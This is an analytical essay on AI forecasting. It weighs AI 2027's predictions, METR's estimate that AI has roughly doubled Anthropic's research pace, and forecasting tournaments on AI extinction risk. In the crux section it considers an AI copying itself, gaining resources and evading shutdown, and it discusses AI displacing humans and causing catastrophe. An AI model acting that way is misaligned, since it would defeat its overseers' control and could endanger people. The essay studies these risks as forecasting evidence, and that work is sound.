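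The reply is partly right. The project estimates that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what the authors had originally believed it to be in April, a delay of about eight months. If uplift then grew as fast as in the scenario, the takeoff would begin around September 2027 instead of in 2035. Multiplying every remaining month by a constant treats a mistake about the starting point as permanently slow growth. But nobody knows yet whether the delay will stay at eight months, and the authors' estimates of uplift are educated guesses, so little can be concluded from this item either way.

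### Predictions that were easy to make

Some of the scenario's correct predictions are weak evidence for its account of superintelligence. In one passage for late 2025, OpenBrain writes a document of rules for its AI and trains the AI to follow it. The AI Futures Project graded this as correct, but admitted that it was "an easy one" and had already been true when the scenario came out. Someone who thought AI progress was about to stop would have predicted it just as confidently, so its being correct doesn't favor the scenario over that view.

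Growth in computing power isn't much better as a test, because companies had already ordered the chips and started on the buildings. Revenue is more useful. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while AI 2027's figure for the leading company was only slightly too low. However, the same respondents also overshot on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of the year. A miss that most forecasters share counts against all of them and doesn't favour one over another. The respondents may not be a very independent comparison group, because the survey came from AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes it as tracking something close to the AI 2027 view of the world.

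One reader of the February grading argued that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different companies were ahead at different things, and that the authors hadn't named the company they had in mind when they graded this item. He also noticed that customers seemed to get the best coding agents about a month after the companies did, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain makes great progress internally. Another reader used GPT-5.4 Pro to redo the estimate in March and got 70%, with a range of 60% to 80%, but the model started from the authors' 65%, so its estimate is hardly independent.

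Because the team expected many details to be wrong, a miss such as the predicted merger of China's AI companies in mid-2026 does little to discredit the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely option only for the high-level claims about timing, misalignment and government involvement. Those claims mostly concern 2027 and later, so for now graders can check only the intermediate trends, which many people who reject the rest of the story would also have extrapolated.

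### Two forecasters and a moving date

Since AI 2027, the authors have forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. Their medians have moved a long way in eight months.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in April. The group cited METR's steeper trend and the commercial success of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. It also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automated research was close, reasoning that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

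In August the authors added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. One extrapolates revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part due to AI.) Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20:

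log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months

That gives May 2028. The date is sensitive to the first number, which people have found hard to measure. If uplift in August was 4, as staff at Anthropic had estimated for themselves in the spring, the date is September 2027. If it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, the date is in spring 2030.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project post, a reader asked why a large speed-up should imply that a company could do without its programmers. If the AI produces nothing without a person to direct it, a programmer who works twenty times as fast is still indispensable. An author replied that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift tracks how much work is left for people. This seems plausible for most of the transition, but it assumes that the last few tasks are no harder to hand over than the earlier ones. Other readers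 distrusted the revenue method, since a company can sell far more of a product without making it much more capable.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave about the same date. He counted the pace calculation, at 75%, as a fourth that agreed, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people guessed the inputs for every method. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming what they already thought, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own values for uplift. The pace calculation isn't separate evidence either, because uplift is one of the things it averages.

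Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, an employer and nearly all their evidence, yet their medians are more than two years apart. The gap was about the same in December 2025, when both medians were later. When a reader asked which milestones would resolve the difference, Lifland agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning" but didn't name one. Their published ranges provide a slow test. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by April 2030, while Lifland gives slightly more than 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the result will favour Lifland's forecast by a likelihood ratio of almost 5.

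### Whether anything could refute it

A reasonable forecaster should expect to move a forecast later when progress is slow and earlier when it is fast, because the current forecast should already average over the possible future ones. Moving in both directions therefore doesn't show that a forecast is impossible to refute. The AI 2027 forecasters also gave specific reasons for each move, and sometimes those reasons counted against them.

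Unlike Paul Christiano before the Olympiad, the AI 2027 forecasters haven't written down in advance how much a given result would change their views. In February 2026 they listed what they would watch and what AI 2027 implied for the end of the year, including an uplift of 1.9 in AI research and a leading company with revenue of $55 billion a year and a value of $2.5 trillion. They didn't say what they would conclude if the figures were half as high. They warned that even with all of these results, it would probably be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

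A more serious gap in the pace method is that it has no rule for deciding when events have departed from the story. The method is to write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and, if they are on track, adjust the speed. A pace of 90% gives early 2027 and 30% gives early 2031, but no pace, however low, leads to the conclusion that the story is wrong. The failed predictions about China could have counted as a change of direction, but the grading recorded them as misses and kept the story's calendar.

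In August they also made their forecasts conditional on AI companies going as fast as technically feasible. Their earlier written explanations had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, though some of them had assumed there would be none. The change makes the forecasts clearer, but harder to check if governments or companies do slow down. The August medians in the table may also not measure quite the same thing as the earlier ones.

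The original scenario is easier to refute than the method. It will have missed its dates if nobody has a superhuman coder by March 2027, and both endings will have missed theirs if there is no superintelligence by mid-2028. Neither miss would be strong evidence against the authors' actual forecasts, since their medians were later. A better test of their central idea will begin when an Automated Coder arrives, whatever the year. In August, Kokotajlo expected an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year after the Automated Coder. If several years pass instead, while AI writes all the code and research advances only a few times faster than before, the authors will have been wrong about the intelligence explosion, even though they were right about coding.

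## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. People can look for that loop long before superintelligence, because it should speed up research inside AI companies by more than added staff and computers can explain. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier within days. Critics question how much of the speed-up is due to AI, and nobody yet knows whether the speed-up will grow.

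### When the loop grows and when it fades

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month. But people and AIs alike find the easy ideas first, and each further gain takes more work than the last. The loop therefore speeds up only if every doubling of the total research effort so far yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. If r is the number of doublings it yields, then:

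next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^((1 − r) / r)

If r is 2 and one doubling takes four months, the next takes 2.8 months and the one after that takes two, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months. If r is 0.5, the doublings take four months, then eight, then sixteen. The feedback loop would then fade even if AI took over all of the research, though progress would still get a boost. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times faster, whether or not progress keeps accelerating.

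Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and people disagree about whether a shortage of it would break the loop. Ryan Greenblatt models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a fixed number of computers, doubling the labour raises research effort only 1.46-fold, so r would have to be above 1.8 instead of 1. According to Davidson, some economists are more pessimistic and think progress is limited by whichever input doesn't speed up, so faster researchers would make little difference without faster growth in computing power.

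### Trials, surveys and lines of code

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

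In February 2026 METR reported that a follow-up study suggested AI was now speeding programmers up, but that the study's design had become unreliable. Many programmers didn't want to do any of their work without AI, so they declined to take part or didn't submit the tasks for which they most wanted it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the follow-up probably understates the speed-up.

Anthropic's staff have given much higher figures. A writer quoted in *wunan's shortform* reported that heavy users of one earlier model estimated their productivity uplift at 2x (median) or more than 3x (mean), and suspected that both numbers were inflated. In the spring of 2026 the figure was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything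 four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. It considers that very unlikely. By October, staff in informal polls on the company's Slack said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

Surveys like these are hard to do well. METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic had used to argue that the danger from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

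Output is easier to count than speed but just as easy to misread. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the same work takes 56% as long, an uplift of about 1.8. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that the eightfold figure implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers.

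### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of Anthropic as a whole in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

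The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later growth look larger than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually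 slow stretch before late 2025.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They based this partly on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

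METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

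### AI or more experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use a lot of computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that computing power for experiments should have grown too. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas, and a sensible company gives them about three times as much computing power to test them. In Greenblatt's model, 55% of the combined effect is then due to AI and 45% to the extra computing power. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research computing.

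Tadepalli calculates how much research computing Anthropic should have added, but does not show how much it did add. He also assumes that more computing power always costs the same per unit. If the cost climbs steeply, the company would add less computing power and AI's share of the credit would be larger. But he calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling to bring that share back to 80%.

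The split matters for the forecast because a loop that depends on more computers can't speed up faster than companies can get them. This is true even if one says that AI caused the whole 80%, on the grounds that the company would have had less reason to buy the extra computing power without it. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one stage of the feedback loop is stronger than they had thought. Tadepalli's argument suggests that this doesn't follow, because a company can also go faster by putting more computing power and people into the same loop.

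### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra treats progress in capabilities as growth in effective compute. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so any speed-up must come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If they accounted for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

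Next she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that the computing power has not sped up. Progress in algorithms then grows with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply the researchers' labour by four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

Her last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. A company that moves twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. That would help more than hiring nine more people for each researcher, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

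Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference. The table starts from Cotra's central range of 2.5 to 3 for algorithms and leaves out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| AI alone doubled progress | 6 to 9 |
| AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, and other causes did the rest | 4 to 6 |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast, and AI explains 80% of that | 2.1 to 2.6 |
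| AI doubled progress, but computing power for experiments rose in step with labour | 2.5 to 3 |

Cotra notes that her answer is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is only weak support for her answer, because METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and a threefold speed-up would also fit them if people overestimate their speed as much as surveys often suggest. Someone who finds a tenfold uplift unbelievable can also reason in the opposite direction and conclude that AI has not doubled Anthropic's progress.

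If the uplift is that large and keeps growing with each model, the next few advances would come very quickly. Cotra says that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, earlier than most outside researchers had projected.

### A result the forecasters' model had nearly ruled out

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is about 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 = 1.74). This puts progress five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now expect one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down, and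 they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

They tried several methods of estimating the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
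| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from the least trustworthy method. The group's old model generates thousands of possible futures, and they kept only the few in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the model gave those futures less than a 4% chance, its other assumptions may also be wrong, and the group hasn't settled on why the forecast missed. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly since May than in most of the futures they had originally kept.

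Someone who starts with a 4% probability that AI has sped progress up by a factor of 1.7 or more should also question the measurement. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the speedup were that large, and 10% of the time if it weren't. After seeing METR report a doubling, that person should raise the probability to 25%. If METR would wrongly report a doubling only 2% of the time, the probability should rise to 63%. So a forecaster who trusted the old model would need to be very sure of METR's methods before accepting the 1.7 figure.

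The forecasters could reply that they never trusted the model that much, and that other evidence supported the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was hardly surprised by METR's result. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds sharply in November had made a mistake before then. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026.

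### A jump, a faster pace or a compounding one

One year of doubled progress isn't enough to predict the next year's progress. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on the index and gained 20 in the past year. One very good model might have added 10 points on top of the usual 10, without a lasting change in pace. The pace might instead have doubled and stayed there, or risen steadily over the year from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate. All three scenarios produce a 20-point gain in the past year, but they lead to gains of about 10, 20 and 30 points, respectively, in the next.

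The case for a single jump has weakened. One unusually large training run could cause a jump, after which growth would return to its earlier pace. Mowshowitz accepts that progress could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, if only released models are counted. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, dated from the day most employees could use them. With these included, a lasting change in pace fits the scores better than a single jump.

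The index doesn't distinguish nearly as well between a pace that has doubled for good and one that is still rising. METR thinks AI's share of the acceleration rose between late 2025 and October 2026, which is a hint that the pace is still rising. But if the overall pace stayed near twice the old rate throughout, AI may only have replaced other causes as they faded, and the company wouldn't have sped up further. Lasting accelerations have also happened without a feedback loop. Epoch AI attributes an earlier one to the arrival of reasoning models, which companies trained to work through problems in steps.

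Davidson separates when AI will automate research from whether an explosion will follow. He updated strongly towards early automation, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster, but only moderately towards an explosion. A modest rise on the index brought a large rise in useful labour, and that labour doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. But a shortage could still appear later, and Davidson learned only a little about r, which measures how much improvement a given amount of research effort produces. If r is too low, the loop fades. In a revised version a week later, Davidson stressed that the evidence does point towards an explosion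 and that many people had missed this, but he still called the update moderate.

### Tuned benchmarks and withheld evidence

A company can raise its benchmark scores without speeding up its research by training its models on tasks that resemble the tests. Suppose a measured growth rate of about 1.9 had a 60% chance if AI had doubled the pace of research, and a 10% chance if AI had made little difference. The likelihood ratio would be 6. If tuning could also produce such a figure, raising the second chance to 30%, the ratio would fall to 2. The ratio would be higher if Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do, as METR suggests, but METR offers this as only one possible explanation.

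Even without tuning, the index covers only tasks with clear answers. It could rise twice as fast while models improved slowly at deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill they would also need for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's models also get nearly everything right on a growing number of the benchmarks. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, since Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

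Readers can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to judge how likely METR was to reach this conclusion if it were false. In METR's favour, it controlled its own methods and conclusions and disclosed where the redactions mattered, and Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. However, METR depends on companies for access and admits that criticising redactions could reduce its future access. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter.

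The redactions are almost no evidence either way. Anthropic explained that the hidden details could help other companies speed up, which is a good reason to withhold them if AI has doubled the pace of research. But a company would guard its training methods just as closely if the gain were small.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two, which suggests that it wasn't simply trying to impress people. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the danger of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's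 early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its incentives are mixed, because this claim may make its shares more attractive but also invites regulators to look more closely.

METR could make this judgment much easier by repeating the assessment in a year. If Anthropic's scores rise by about as much as they did in the past year, AI will have given research a lasting boost without any sign of compounding. If the rise is 50% larger, and computing power for experiments has grown no faster than before, that will be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop than anything METR could publish this November.

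## Forecasting tournaments: does short-range accuracy say whom to trust about the long range?

Until somebody repeats METR's measurement, a person who can't judge the technical arguments might trust whichever forecasters have predicted AI well so far. That is part of the case for listening to Daniel Kokotajlo. This approach works only if people who are right about the next few years also tend to be right about the rest of the century. Nobody can check the later forecasts yet. But a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, made it possible to check whether forecasters who were accurate about the short range at least hold different long-range views from those who were not.

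### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a past tournament held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. That tournament was about world politics, and most of its questions had answers within a year or so.

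The 172 questions in the 2022 tournament covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, over periods from the next few years to the end of the century. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed much more about AI in the near term. For example, the median expert expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. This agreement limited how much the early results could show about which group was more accurate.

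### Level overall, and both wrong about AI

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four results in AI that did occur:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
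| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, most of all on the Olympiad. The experts' 8.6% is close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky, and the superforecasters gave a much lower probability than either man.

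Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios between 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so anyone who misjudged that would have missed all of them. If they amount to one result, the ratio is nearer 3. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now give the experts' view between 74% and 98% of the weight.

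Over all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. The experts did better on AI but lost that advantage on climate technology, because they predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts also forecast a lower cost for hydrogen made with renewable electricity than the superforecasters did, and the actual cost was higher than either group expected. Trusting specialists about their own technology would therefore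 not have worked as a general rule.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions partly reflects a habit of expecting little change. That habit is usually sensible, but it is little evidence that a forecaster can judge whether AI will be an exception.

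### Accuracy and worry

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risks. The institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the dangers by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Someone who wanted to adopt the best forecasters' view of AI risk would have found that it did not differ noticeably from the worst forecasters' view.

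A weak link could still exist. With at most 169 people, chance can shift a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, and luck in the scores would make any real relationship look weaker. The score also mixes subjects, so an error about the price of hydrogen lowers it as much as an error about AI.

Scored on the AI questions alone, the experts did better, and as a group they were also more worried about extinction. But their success is hardly evidence for their 3% forecast, because the results in the table are about how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill everyone.

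More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he hasn't, it will be only 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

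### Looking for questions that would change minds

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament and had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

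The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

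The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each person must think catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen, using the rule that today's estimate is the average of the possible later ones.

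They scored a crux by its value of information, which measures how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. Let p be her current probability of catastrophe and q her probability after the answer. The size of the change is:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Her value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Logarithms give a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than subtracting one percentage from the other would, which matters because the sceptics' estimates were so low.

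Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. She will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if AI shows this ability by then and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. She expects to move by 5.6 percentage points on average, but the value of information from this crux is only 0.0045, about 2% of the 0.217 she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Questions like this were among the best that the concerned group found.

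### How much the best cruxes would settle

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The sceptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
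| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. When the organisers paired each of the eleven sceptics with each of the eleven concerned participants, it was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. In the pair they use as typical, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the three abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic's view would hardly change. If METR doesn't find them, the gap would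 shrink to about 19 points. The expected gap is a little under 22 points if the first outcome has a 22% chance, which is a compromise between the two people's own estimates. On the study's logarithmic scale, this removes about 5% of their disagreement.

Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned group lowering its estimate slightly if 2030 arrives without evidence of these abilities. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if the evidence appeared, but they think this so unlikely that it adds little to the score. Their low starting estimate also limits the chance they can give to such a large increase, since someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later reaching 1%.

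Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the safety researchers in the table halved their estimates, most of the sceptics wouldn't adjust theirs at all. The researchers are unlikely to do that, and if they didn't, the concerned group would become slightly more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculate that the question would on average widen the gap between the groups by about 10%. Rapid economic growth and many measures of AI ability were poor cruxes, even though people often argue about them.

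Each score covers a single question. Nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising events happened together, so a combination could close more of the gap than any one event. Each group also had only eleven people, so the ranking of most questions below the top few could depend on who happened to take part.

### A crux that has probably come due

One of the quick questions asked whether, by 2030, an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any then unsolved problem on either the Millennium list or the list that the mathematician David Hilbert drew up in 1900. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, is on both lists. The written rules require Open Philanthropy researchers to judge whether the key pieces of the solution came from the AI. If so, the answer is yes, three years before the deadline.

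The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in the sceptics' favour, the opposite of what happened with the tournament's AI questions. The ratio comes from medians of ten-minute guesses, so it shouldn't change anyone's trust in either group much.

According to both groups' own forecasts, the proof should barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% after such a proof and about 24% without one, and the median sceptic expected 0.12% and 0.10%. Yudkowsky treats the proof as a warning sign, but the concerned group had expected to be, if anything, slightly less worried after it. They might answer differently now, because the question didn't distinguish a proof in 2026 from one in 2029, and the earlier date suggests faster progress. The METR question stays open until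 the end of 2030 unless METR or a similar group reports all three abilities sooner.

### Where the disagreement lies

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI, the median estimates imply that the chance of catastrophe once it exists is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. So the groups disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and progress before then is poor evidence about that.

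The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that important tasks would continue to need people, that robots would lag far behind software, and that society would notice dangers and respond. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard. However, they saw a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40%. They expected nearly all of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later.

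That should make the sceptics more sensitive to fast progress than their answers about cruxes suggest. If they feel fairly safe until 2100 because they expect AI to take centuries to gain power, then evidence that it is developing much faster than they thought should lead them to expect some of the later danger this century. A sceptic could reply that olympiad medals are not evidence about robots or how quickly companies adopt new technology, which is where he expects the delay.

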